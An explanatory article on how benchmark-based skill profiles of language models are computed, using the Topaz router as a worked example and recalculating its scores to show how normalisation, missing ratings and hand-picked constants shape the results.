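# Skill profiles of language models: how they are built from benchmark scores and how far they can be checked

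## What is a skill profile, and what does it mean to audit one?

A skill profile is a set of scores for one language model, with one score for each skill, such as mathematics, coding or factual knowledge. Language models are the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and developers usually compare them by their results on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. People who build profiles mostly use published benchmark results instead of writing new tests. They draw up a list of skills (a skill taxonomy), decide which skills each benchmark tests, and combine the results into one score per skill.

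An overall score is of limited help in choosing a model for a particular job. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with a score of 53 on the Intelligence Index, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis produces by combining several benchmarks into one number. But on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. That seven-point difference should matter to an insurer that wants a model to read policies, but it may not matter to a company that wants one to write code.

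Averaging hides such differences. For the October 2026 version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) weighted four areas equally: knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. A model that gains ten points in coding and loses ten in science therefore keeps the same total. Even the top-ranked model can have a weak area. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 professional domains, but still called it bad at software engineering.

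The table below shows the skill profiles of four of the five models in *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (Okamoto, Erol and Riedl, 2026). The paper's Topaz system built the profiles from leaderboard scores of February 2026. The models are no longer the newest, but the pattern is useful. A score of 1 would mean that a model had the top result in the group on every benchmark that counted towards the skill, so 0.660 in mathematics does not mean that the model got 66% of mathematics questions right. The last row is a plain average of the eight scores above it.

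| Skill | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Small 3.1 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.660 | 0.506 | 0.991 | 0.967 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.626 | 0.578 | 0.974 | 0.966 |
| Code generation | 0.433 | 0.593 | 0.992 | 0.974 |
| Tool use | 0.504 | 0.544 | 0.849 | 0.988 |
| Factual knowledge | 0.826 | 0.704 | 0.981 | 0.955 |
| Writing quality | 0.851 | 0.872 | 0.971 | 0.969 |
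| Instruction following | 0.719 | 0.763 | 0.903 | 0.979 |
| Summarization | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.995 | 0.963 |
| Average | 0.680 | 0.672 | 0.957 | 0.970 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small 3.1 have nearly the same average score. If the profile is right, a developer should use Llama for calculations, Mistral for code, and the cheaper model, which is also Mistral, for summaries.

Developers are the most obvious users of such a table. *Trust by Design* (Okamoto, Erol and Matlin, 2026) describes a team choosing a model for a financial analysis tool. GPT-5 costs $10 per million tokens (short chunks of text), and Llama 3.3 70B costs $0.88. A model with 85% overall accuracy might be excellent at numerical reasoning but poor at reasoning about the order of events, so it would suit some financial tasks but not others. If the cheaper model is good enough at the skills the tool needs, the team cuts its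 bill by about 90%.

Routers make the same choice automatically. A router is software that passes each request, or each part of a larger job, to one of several models. In the Topaz case study of a customer-support workflow, the router sent ticket sorting to Mistral Small 3.1 and technical diagnosis to Gemini 3 Pro, whose input price was 20 times as high. Researchers, by contrast, use profiles to find where a model is weak. One tool for this, EvalTree, arranges skills in a hierarchy from broad to narrow, so that a researcher can see at what level a model begins to fail.

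### The tests behind the scores

Three benchmarks and one kind of rating supply much of the raw material for profiles like the one above.

**MMLU-Pro** is a multiple-choice exam that Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built from an older exam, MMLU, and three collections of science and mathematics problems. It has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, including law, physics and psychology. Most questions (83%) have ten options and the rest have fewer, so random guessing gets slightly more than 10% right. In the original set-up, the model sees five worked examples from the subject, then writes out its reasoning and ends with a letter. A program searches the text for a phrase such as "answer is (C)". If it finds no letter in either of two expected forms, it picks an option at random. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, which evaluators can also report by subject.

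**GPQA** (Google-Proof Q&A) is smaller and harder. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from outside the field get 34% right, even with free use of the web, while experts with doctorates get 65%. Evaluators mostly run a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let an observer tell them apart. In the version described in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the prompt contains the question, four options and an instruction to answer with a letter in a fixed format. The score is accuracy, and random guessing earns 25% on average. The same page gives 69.7% as the human expert baseline. Models passed that baseline long ago, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*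 lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

**SWE-bench** tests models on repairing software instead of answering questions. When people find a fault in a public software project, they often report it on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Somebody later submits a fix, usually with tests that confirm it works. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned 2,294 such cases from 12 popular Python projects into tasks. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The average report is 195 words long, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, of which the human fix changed about 33.

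Tests that the model never sees determine the result. Some failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the model's patch fixes the bug. Others passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The best model of 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

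Most developers came to report SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 professional developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers rated each task separately, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. Models usually attempt these tasks inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model prompts, tools and repeated steps, so a score reflects both the model and its scaffold. The top score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark because of faulty tests and leaked solutions (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

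**Elo-style ratings** are calculated from users' votes and need no answer key. The best-known source is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on named models do not count towards the ranking.

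To turn votes into ratings, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each language model gets one number, its coefficient. If model A has coefficient a and model B has coefficient b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The probability is one half when the coefficients are equal, and it approaches 1 as a increases relative to b. A computer then searches for the coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding 5 to every coefficient would leave each difference b − a, and so each prediction, unchanged. This means that only the gaps between ratings are informative, and the zero point is set by convention.

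The four-digit ratings come from the Elo system used in chess. The expected score of a player with rating A against one with rating B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), a formula that ElementsHQ's *Rating System* applies to language models. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so a lead of 100 points predicts that the stronger side wins 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%, whether the ratings are near 1000 or near 2000. Arena at first published Elo scores, which are adjusted after every match. It switched to Bradley-Terry coefficients, which it fits to all its votes together, because, as Chiang and colleagues explain, they are better for statistical estimation. Arena still multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings, which it calls "a purely cosmetic transformation".

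### From an answer to a profile

Between a model's answer and a number in a profile there are several steps, and different people often carry them out. GPQA Diamond can serve as the example:

1. **Item.** The model answers one question, and a program marks the answer right or wrong.
2. **Score.** The evaluator divides the number of right answers by 198, often after repeating the whole test and averaging the runs.
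3. **Leaderboard entry.** A website publishes the score beside the model's name in a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models.
4. **Skill weight.** The builder of the profile decides what share of the benchmark's score to credit to each skill. Often the builder hands this decision to another language model, the profiler, which reads a description of the benchmark and perhaps a few sample items. The profiler behind the table above credited 45% of GPQA Diamond to logical reasoning, 35% to factual knowledge and 20% to mathematics.
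5. **Formula.** A formula, commonly a weighted average, combines the results of all the benchmarks that count towards a skill.
6. **Profile.** The builder sets the results for all the skills side by side.

Each SWE-bench item is a code repair task, graded by running hidden tests. Arena uses votes instead of marked answers, and each leaderboard entry lists a rating, its margin of error and the number of votes. Some methods skip the leaderboard and estimate skills directly from the answers to individual items.

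The steps discard information. Suppose two models each answer 150 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly. If the 48 questions each model missed are all different, the models differ on 96 questions, nearly half the test, but their leaderboard entries are identical. The skill weights cannot recover this difference, because each benchmark's weights are the same for every model. Even if one model failed for lack of knowledge and the other through bad reasoning, GPQA Diamond would add the same amount to both models' knowledge scores, and likewise for their reasoning scores.

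### Reliability, construct validity and auditability

Whether anyone should trust the resulting numbers depends on three properties, which are easy to run together.

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. Inspect Evals reports 65.2% for GPT-5.1 on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. That error is the square root of 0.652 × 0.348 / 198, where 198 is the number of questions. It estimates how much the score would typically shift with a different sample of questions from a larger pool of similar ones. A profile has further sources of variation, since a profiler may give different weights when asked again.

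Construct validity is how far a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The skill weights in a profile depend on assumptions about it. For example, a builder who credits 40% of MMLU-Pro to factual knowledge assumes that differences in knowledge explain a good part of the differences between models' scores on that exam. This assumption can be wrong even if repeated runs give consistent scores.

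Auditability is how far an outsider can retrace, recompute and challenge a published score. To retrace a score, the outsider needs the model's actual answers and the mark for each. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results, publishes these logs for most of the tests it runs itself. To recompute the score, the outsider also needs the exact code and settings, and Epoch AI says that "full auditability" will require tying each run to one precise version of its code. To challenge the score, the outsider also needs enough evidence to show that an input was wrong, even if the calculation was correct. Okamoto and colleagues use the word more narrowly for Topaz. They want developers to be able to audit which skill scores the router compared and how it weighed them against cost. A developer could follow that record without learning whether the underlying benchmark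 scores were any good.

A case from Epoch AI's own tests shows how far apart tracing a number and trusting it can be. Three older models scored below the 25% that guessing would earn on GPQA Diamond. One of them, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% over 16 runs, so a single unlucky run cannot explain it. The cause was formatting. The scoring program gave no points unless the answer appeared in the form "Answer:" followed by a letter, and these models often wrote it some other way. (On MMLU-Pro the random pick would have softened the same fault.)

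Suppose a builder puts that 15% into a profile whose factual knowledge score combines two benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, with a weight of 0.35, and MMLU-Pro, with a weight of 0.40 and an invented score of 30%. The skill score is (0.35 × 15 + 0.40 × 30) / 0.75, which is 23%. If the model had guessed on GPQA Diamond in the right format, it could have expected 25% on that benchmark and about 28% for the skill. An outsider can retrace every step of the calculation, from the log of each answer to the final division, and will find no mistake in the arithmetic. But the 23% understates what the model knows, because the model lost points for failing to follow a formatting instruction.

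This error was easy to notice because the score was below chance. If another model lost 20 points in the same way and ended at 60%, it would look like a model of middling ability, and only someone who read its answers would discover the error.

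## How is a profile computed from published leaderboard scores?

Topaz, the router whose profiles appear in the first table above, takes its skill scores entirely from benchmark results that other people have published, so building a profile takes little computation. Okamoto and colleagues presented it at a workshop on explainable AI in April 2026. Their earlier design, BELLA, needed a second language model to read every answer and list the skills that the answer showed or lacked. A model's score for a skill was then the fraction of the items needing that skill on which the model had shown it. Topaz needs only one number per model and benchmark, plus a table of the skills each benchmark tests.

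It uses ten benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified are familiar from the previous section. The other seven are:

- **LiveCodeBench**, a collection of problems from programming competitions
- **MMMU**, 11,500 college-level questions that come with images such as charts and chemical structures
- **MATH-500**, 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions
- **AIME 2024**, a harder mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999
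- **BFCL v4**, a test of whether models call software functions correctly
- **TextArena**, Arena's rating from users' votes on ordinary chat
- **SearchArena**, the same kind of rating for answers that draw on a web search

Okamoto and colleagues took the scores for seven of the benchmarks from Vals AI, a company that tests models and publishes the results. They took the rest from Arena and the BFCL leaderboard, and used LLM Stats to cover some models more fully.

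### Dividing a benchmark among skills

The profiler is Gemini 3 Flash, a small and fast model from Google. For each benchmark it receives a description, definitions of the eight skills and up to five sample items. The prompt tells it to give each skill a weight, to make the weights add up to 1, and to write one sentence in defence of every weight above zero. It also tells the profiler to be "aggressive about zeroing out irrelevant skills", because most benchmarks involve only two to four. These are the weights it returned, with the highest score that any of the five models reached on each benchmark:

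| Benchmark | Math | Logic | Code | Tools | Facts | Writing | Instructions | Summaries | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.30 | 0.30 | – | – | 0.40 | – | – | – | 90.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.20 | 0.45 | – | – | 0.35 | – | – | – | 91.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – | – | – | – | 75.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | – | – | – | 0.10 | – | 86.41 |
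| MMMU | 0.30 | 0.30 | – | – | 0.40 | – | – | – | 87.63 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.30 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 96.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.70 | 0.30 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 96.88 |
| BFCL v4 | – | 0.15 | – | 0.70 | – | – | 0.15 | – | 77.47 |
| TextArena | – | 0.15 | – | – | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | – | 1481 |
| SearchArena | – | – | – | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | 0.30 | 1224 |

Every row has two to four skills, as the prompt suggested, so the instruction may partly explain the many empty cells, as well as the benchmarks themselves. Two pairs of rows are identical. In one pair, MMMU has the same weights as MMLU-Pro, although MMMU's questions require the model to interpret images, which none of the eight skills covers. The arithmetic that follows is the same whether or not the weights are right.

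### The formula

The benchmarks use different scales, so Topaz first divides each score by the top score in the last column:

S̃(m,b) = S(m,b) / S_max(b)

Here m is a model, b is a benchmark, S(m,b) is the model's published score on b, and S_max(b) is the best score on b among the five models. The result, S̃(m,b), is 1 for the best model and less for the others. Topaz treats Arena ratings the same way, even though their zero point is a convention.

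The score for a skill is then a weighted average:

C(m,s) = Σ_b [w(b,s) × S̃(m,b)] / Σ_b w(b,s)

C(m,s) is the capability of model m in skill s, w(b,s) is the weight in the table for benchmark b and skill s, and Σ_b means the sum over all ten benchmarks. A benchmark with no weight for the skill adds nothing to either sum. The weights add up to 2.65 for logic but only 0.30 for summarization, so without dividing by these totals, every model would look far better at logic than at summarization.

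Code generation is the easiest skill to work through, since only two benchmarks count towards it. SWE-bench Verified has a weight of 0.30 and LiveCodeBench 0.50, which makes 0.80 in all. Suppose an invented model scores 60 on the first and 70 on the second:

C = (0.30 × 60/75.4 + 0.50 × 70/86.41) / 0.80 = (0.239 + 0.405) / 0.80 ≈ 0.80

The weight of 0.30 does not mean that SWE-bench Verified supplies 30% of the code score. Its share is 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%, and LiveCodeBench supplies the other 62.5%. The same division gives each benchmark's share of every skill:

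| Skill | Sum of weights | Share of each benchmark in the skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 2.30 | MATH-500 and AIME 30.4% each, MMMU and MMLU-Pro 13.0% each, GPQA Diamond 8.7%, LiveCodeBench 4.3% |
| Logical reasoning | 2.65 | GPQA Diamond 17.0%, SWE-bench Verified 15.1%, five others 11.3% each, TextArena and BFCL 5.7% each |
| Code generation | 0.80 | LiveCodeBench 62.5%, SWE-bench Verified 37.5% |
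| Tool use | 1.30 | BFCL 53.8%, SWE-bench Verified and SearchArena 23.1% each |
| Factual knowledge | 1.50 | MMLU-Pro and MMMU 26.7% each, GPQA Diamond 23.3%, SearchArena 13.3%, TextArena 10.0% |
| Writing quality | 0.55 | TextArena 63.6%, SearchArena 36.4% |
| Instruction following | 0.60 | TextArena 58.3%, BFCL 25.0%, LiveCodeBench 16.7% |
| Summarization | 0.30 | SearchArena 100% |

About half of the factual knowledge score comes from two text-only exams, more than a quarter from questions about images, and 23.3% from users' votes, which depend on more than factual accuracy. A ten-point gain on GPQA Diamond would raise a model's factual knowledge score by 0.233 × 10/91.67, or about 0.025.

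The summarization score has the narrowest basis, since it is only the model's SearchArena rating divided by 1224. A developer who uses this profile to choose a model for summarization is choosing it for how much users liked its answers to search questions. The logical reasoning score has the broadest basis, since nine of the ten benchmarks count towards it. A high score there means little more than that the model does well on benchmarks in general.

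### The published profiles

These are the profiles of all five models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which the earlier table left out. The last column gives the price in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

| Model | Math | Logic | Code | Tools | Facts | Writing | Instructions | Summaries | Price in / out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.953 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 2.00 / 12.00 |
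| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 0.963 | 5.00 / 25.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.992 | 0.849 | 0.981 | 0.971 | 0.903 | 0.995 | 1.75 / 14.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.433 | 0.504 | 0.826 | 0.851 | 0.719 | 0.817 | 0.15 / 0.60 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.506 | 0.578 | 0.593 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.872 | 0.763 | 0.817 | 0.10 / 0.30 |

Gemini 3 Pro's profile is close to 1 almost everywhere because the model set many of the top scores. Vals AI's *Gemini 3 Pro (11/25)* (2025) lists it at 91.67% on GPQA Diamond, 90.10% on MMLU-Pro and 86.41% on LiveCodeBench, which are the highest scores for those benchmarks in the table of weights.

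Public scores also allow a partial check of the code column. In LiveCodeBench, the model reads a competition problem with a few example inputs and outputs, writes a Python program, and gets credit if the program passes hidden tests. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) reports 85.36% for GPT-5.2, which contributes 0.625 × 85.36/86.41 = 0.617 to the code score. If GPT-5.2 had the group's best result on SWE-bench Verified, it would add the full 0.375, and the total would be 0.992, which matches the published figure.

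The calculation gives an implausible result for Mistral Small 3.1. Vals AI reports a score of 31.82% on LiveCodeBench, which contributes 0.230. To reach its published 0.593, the model would have had to resolve about 73% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, close to the best result in the group, which is hard to believe of a small model from early 2025. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Mistral Large 3, a bigger and later model from the same company, at 41.4%. For Llama 4 Maverick, the same calculation implies a plausible 18% or so. Perhaps Okamoto and colleagues used a different LiveCodeBench score for Mistral, or there is a mistake in the data. They name their sources but do not print the raw scores.

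A developer who used the code column to choose between the two cheap models would pick Mistral for programming. But on LiveCodeBench, the larger of the two components, Llama solved 47.25% of the problems and Mistral only 31.82%.

Vals AI has archived the leaderboards for both components of the code score, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, and no longer tests new models on them because the leading scores are too high to be informative. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, far above Topaz's maximum of 75.4, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 90.52% on LiveCodeBench. Anyone adding this winter's models to Topaz would need a new source for the entire code column.

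### Matching a profile to a task

A router also needs a description of what each task requires. Topaz's user describes the steps of a workflow, and the profiler assigns each step weights across the same eight skills, which again add up to 1. In response to a second prompt containing all the steps, the profiler estimates how complex each step is compared with the others, how much an error would matter, and how many tokens the step is likely to use.

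Topaz then calculates how well each model fits each step:

Match(m,t) = Σ_s R(t,s) × min(1, C(m,s) / (k(t) × R(t,s)))

In this formula, t is the task, R(t,s) is the weight of skill s in it, and k(t) is the task's complexity, which lies between 0 and 1. The sum covers the skills with a weight above zero. The required level of each skill is k(t) × R(t,s), and the fraction compares the model's capability with that level. The "min" caps the fraction at 1, so a model gets no credit for exceeding a requirement, and excellent writing cannot make up for poor logic. A match of 1 means the model meets every requirement.

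Before the comparison, Topaz multiplies all capabilities by 0.2, a constant that Okamoto and colleagues chose by hand. Without it, every model would perfectly match every task in their case study.

Technical diagnosis, the hardest step in that study, has a complexity of 0.95. Its weights are 0.40 for logic, 0.30 for tool use, 0.20 for summarization and 0.10 for instruction following. The required level of logic is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. Gemini 3 Pro's level is 0.2 × 0.988 = 0.198, about 52% of the requirement, so it scores 52% of 0.40, or 0.208. In tool use it scores 0.201 out of 0.30. It fully meets the other two requirements, so its match is 0.208 + 0.201 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.709. Claude Opus 4.5 reaches 0.711 because it is better at tool use, and Mistral Small 3.1 reaches about 0.51.

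When a model falls short in a skill, R(t,s) cancels out of the formula and the credit is C(m,s)/k(t). The skill's weight therefore limits how much credit a model can earn but doesn't affect the value of an improvement below that limit. In technical diagnosis, for a model that falls short in both skills, an extra 0.01 in tool use adds as much credit as an extra 0.01 in logic, even though the profiler gave logic the larger weight.

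Finally, Topaz sets the match against the price and picks the model with the highest value of

q × max(1 − c, 0.01) × Match − c × max(1 − q, 0.01) × Cost

The developer chooses c, the importance of saving money across the whole workflow, from 0 to 1. The profiler proposes q, the importance of quality in this step, and the developer can change it. Cost runs from 0 for the cheapest of the five models to 1 for the most expensive, and the two floors of 0.01 keep either side from falling to zero. With c at 0.5, Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.354 in technical diagnosis and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.351, because Claude's higher price outweighs its slightly better match.

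### What the case study tested

Okamoto and colleagues applied all this to one customer-support workflow with six steps. The table shows which model Topaz chose for each step as saving money became more important.

| Step | Complexity (k) | Importance of quality (q) | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket classification | 0.25 | 0.65 | Gemini | Mistral | Mistral |
| Knowledge base search | 0.50 | 0.55 | Claude | Gemini | Mistral |
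| Technical diagnosis | 0.95 | 1.00 | Claude | Gemini | Gemini |
| Refund calculation | 0.80 | 0.95 | Gemini | Gemini | Mistral |
| Response drafting | 0.60 | 0.90 | Gemini | Gemini | Mistral |
| Escalation summary | 0.30 | 0.40 | Gemini | Mistral | Mistral |

The choices look sensible, since cheaper models replace the expensive ones on the easy steps first and the hardest step has a strong model throughout. So the case study shows that the formulas respond to a developer's preferences in the intended direction.

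The study does not show that the chosen models do the work well. It reports no results from real tickets, no accuracy checks on refunds and no comparison with a simpler rule, such as sending everything to Gemini 3 Pro. Okamoto and colleagues describe the match score as expected output quality but leave comparing it with actual output to future work. They also conclude that the generated explanations let developers verify that savings come from cheap models being good enough, "rather than hidden quality loss". But their own scores imply a loss in at least one case, because with c at 1, refund calculation goes to Mistral, whose match for that step is about 0.46, against 0.70 for Gemini.

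They also didn't test the explanations, which a language model writes from the record of each decision. In a second version of the router, the developer sets a budget and Topaz searches for the best combination of models within it. With a budget of $50 for 1,000 runs of the workflow, Topaz assigned technical diagnosis to Gemini, and the generated explanation said that Claude would have exceeded the budget. With $100, it assigned that step to Claude and changed nothing else. But at the paper's own prices and token estimates, the combination with Claude costs about $48.50, so the explanation would mislead a developer about what $50 could buy.

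Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) go further in testing profiles of this kind. *HyDRA* describes a Microsoft router for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. It also builds its profiles from weighted averages of public benchmark scores, but they cover only four skills: reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use. A small model estimates how much of each skill a request needs, and the router picks the cheapest model that does not fall too far short of those needs.

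On SWE-bench Verified, HyDRA's routing by profile resolved 74.0% of the tasks at 54.1% less cost than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resolved 74.2%. Using GPT-5.3 Codex for every task resolved 73.4% and saved 57.3%, so one well-chosen model did about as well as the router on this benchmark. The test was also not fully independent, because the profiles had drawn on SWE-bench Verified results.

Garg and colleagues also ran a two-week trial with nearly a million Copilot users in each of two groups. Compared with the previous router, HyDRA cut errors per turn by 17.7% and the median time to complete a response by 6.4%. Topaz has no such evidence from real use. But HyDRA and the previous router differed in more than their profiles, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from the skill scores.

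The most direct alternative is to run the models in the application itself. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) did this with three applications at the software company EPAM. One was a support agent that worked with tickets, documents and email. They counted the changes the agent actually made in those systems, which averaged between 0.5 and 1.8 per run, depending on the model. Another application converts databases between systems. They checked 216 pieces of its converted code against a real database and could show that only 108 were correct, fewer than the application had reported as successes. These results apply to EPAM's applications and cannot rank models in general. They assume that a team has already used public leaderboards to draw up a shortlist, and a profile like Topaz's could serve the same purpose.

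## How much do the formula's own choices shape the profile?

Before Topaz can take a weighted average, someone has to choose what counts as zero and as the top score on each benchmark, what to enter when a score is missing, and how to compare a capability with a task's needs. Okamoto and colleagues publish enough numbers for a reader to redo the calculation with other choices. The recalculations below are not theirs and use their rounded figures, so the last digit may be off by one.

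### Ratings have no fixed zero

Dividing by the best score makes sense for an exam because zero means no right answers, so a model with 45% has half as many as a model with 90%. Arena's ratings have no such zero, because the 1000 that Arena adds to every coefficient is only a convention.

Suppose a model has a rating of 1281 and the best chat model has 1481, the maximum in Topaz's table. Topaz divides the first rating by the second and gets 0.865. If Arena had added 2000 to every rating instead of 1000, the ratings would be 2281 and 2481, and the ratio would be 0.919. The gap would still be 200 points, and by the chess formula the weaker model should still win 24% of the votes.

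Anchors differ in practice. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* presents the site's ranking code, and in its example run on a set of released votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first with a score of 1124. A model 100 points behind the leader would get a ratio of 0.911 on that scale, but 0.932 on a scale where the leader scores 1481.

The writing quality score is especially sensitive to the formula's choices, because both of its benchmarks, TextArena and SearchArena, are ratings based on votes. The published profiles imply TextArena ratings of about 1440 for Claude Opus 4.5, 1338 for Mistral Small 3.1 and 1289 for Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows the writing scores that Topaz's formula would give if Arena raised or lowered all its ratings by the same amount.

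| Model | 1000 subtracted | As published | 1000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.873 | 0.969 | 0.982 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.447 | 0.872 | 0.927 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.382 | 0.851 | 0.914 |

The order stays the same, but the gaps between scores change. From the same votes, Llama's writing score is 88% of Claude's in the published profile and 44% in the first column. These gaps matter because the router uses the size of the scores.

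The position of the zero also changes how much a benchmark counts. Llama is the weakest of the five models on both TextArena and LiveCodeBench, but the published profiles imply a ratio of 0.87 on the first and 0.55 on the second, which puts it 0.13 and 0.45 short of the top. Instruction following draws 58.3% of its weight from TextArena and 16.7% from LiveCodeBench, a three-and-a-half-fold difference. Llama still loses 0.076 through each benchmark, because its larger shortfall on LiveCodeBench makes up for the smaller weight.

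### Scores for models that nobody rated

Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small 3.1 have the same summarization score, 0.817. This score depends only on SearchArena, where the maximum rating is 1224. Since 1000/1224 is 0.817, two models from different companies would both have ratings at or very close to 1000.

The top rating on the board that Arena (2026) published on 29 January was 1224. Dividing three of the other ratings, 1219, 1218 and 1179, by 1224 gives 0.996, 0.995 and 0.963, which are the summarization scores of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The board had 19 entries, and the lowest rating was 1008. None of the entries came from Meta, which makes Llama, or from Mistral AI.

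These models are absent because a model without a search version on Arena gets no votes in the site's search comparisons. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 24,000 paired conversations with models that can search the web, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists the entrants under names such as "gpt-5.2-search".

The most likely explanation for the two identical scores is that Topaz fills in a missing rating with 1000, the value Arena's scale gives to a coefficient of zero. This is an inference, since Okamoto and colleagues don't mention a default value.

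If the inference is right, the default affects tool use and writing as well as summarization. SearchArena has 23.1% of the weight in the tool-use score. Leaving the missing rating out of both sums in the formula would lower Llama's tool-use score from 0.504 to 0.410 and Mistral's from 0.544 to 0.462. It would raise their writing scores slightly, to 0.870 for Llama and 0.903 for Mistral, and leave their summarization scores blank.

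The router has no information about which scores are placeholders. Summarization counts for half of the match for writing the escalation summary, one of the six steps in the customer-support workflow. The required level is 0.15, and Topaz scales Mistral's 0.817 down to 0.163, which is enough for a perfect match. Without credit for summarization, Mistral's match for this step would be 0.50.

Gaps like this are common. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) attributes many of them to the cost of running models and the computing power that some tests require. How an evaluator fills the gaps can matter more than the weights. In *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through interactive behavioural experiments, the models ranked in the same order under four different sets of weights when scores were averaged over all sessions. But one Qwen3 model scored 26.4 over all its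 sessions and 48.3 over the 41 that produced a measurable result. *CogArena* therefore reports coverage beside every composite score. A Topaz profile could do the same, which would show that Mistral's model had results on one of the two writing benchmarks and none for summarization.

### The best score, but among which models?

The text of the Topaz paper defines the maximum as the best score among the models under comparison, but a note under its table of weights defines it as the highest score of any model. The summarization column fits the note, because the best of the five models, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 0.996, and it would score exactly 1 if the maximum came from those five. The score of 1224 on the January board belonged to another Google model, probably Gemini 3 Flash, which joined the board that day and which Topaz uses as its profiler.

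Under the second definition, a model's profile can change when a company outside the comparison releases a model. By 25 February, Arena (2026) had a new leader with a rating of 1255. If another model's rating had stayed at 1219, its summarization score would still have dropped from 0.996 to 0.971.

New maxima can reverse the order of two models. Suppose one model leads another by 10 points on SWE-bench Verified and trails it by 6 points on LiveCodeBench. With Topaz's maxima of 75.4 and 86.41, the first model is ahead in code generation by 0.006. With the top scores of September 2026, 97.0 and 90.52, it is behind by 0.003, because the higher maximum on SWE-bench Verified makes each point there worth less.

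Cost has the same weakness, since Topaz places every price on a scale from the cheapest model to the most expensive. For technical diagnosis, the paper prints a cost of 0.144 for Gemini 3 Pro, but the prices in its table give about 0.44. The printed figure fits if the calculation used three times the listed price for Claude Opus 4.5, the most expensive model. That would also explain why Topaz did not select Claude at a budget of $50, even though the whole combination costs $48.50 at the listed prices. With Claude's price tripled, the combination costs about $93.50, which is over $50 but under $100.

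Okamoto and colleagues do not mention a different price, so this error too is an inference. But using the listed prices would change the result. With cost and quality weighted equally (c = 0.5), Mistral would replace Gemini for the knowledge base search, with a final score of 0.225 against Gemini's 0.165.

### A constant that picks the winner

With Topaz's hand-picked constant of 0.2, each skill adds

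min(R, 0.2 × C / k)

to the match, where R is the task's need for the skill, C is the model's score and k is the task's complexity. R only caps the credit. A larger constant brings more skills up to their caps, and once two models have both reached the cap in a skill, that skill can no longer separate them.

Technical diagnosis is an example of how the formula's choices affect the profile. Claude Opus 4.5 scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro on tool use (0.988 against 0.953), while Gemini scores higher on logic (0.988 against 0.966) and summarization (0.996 against 0.963).

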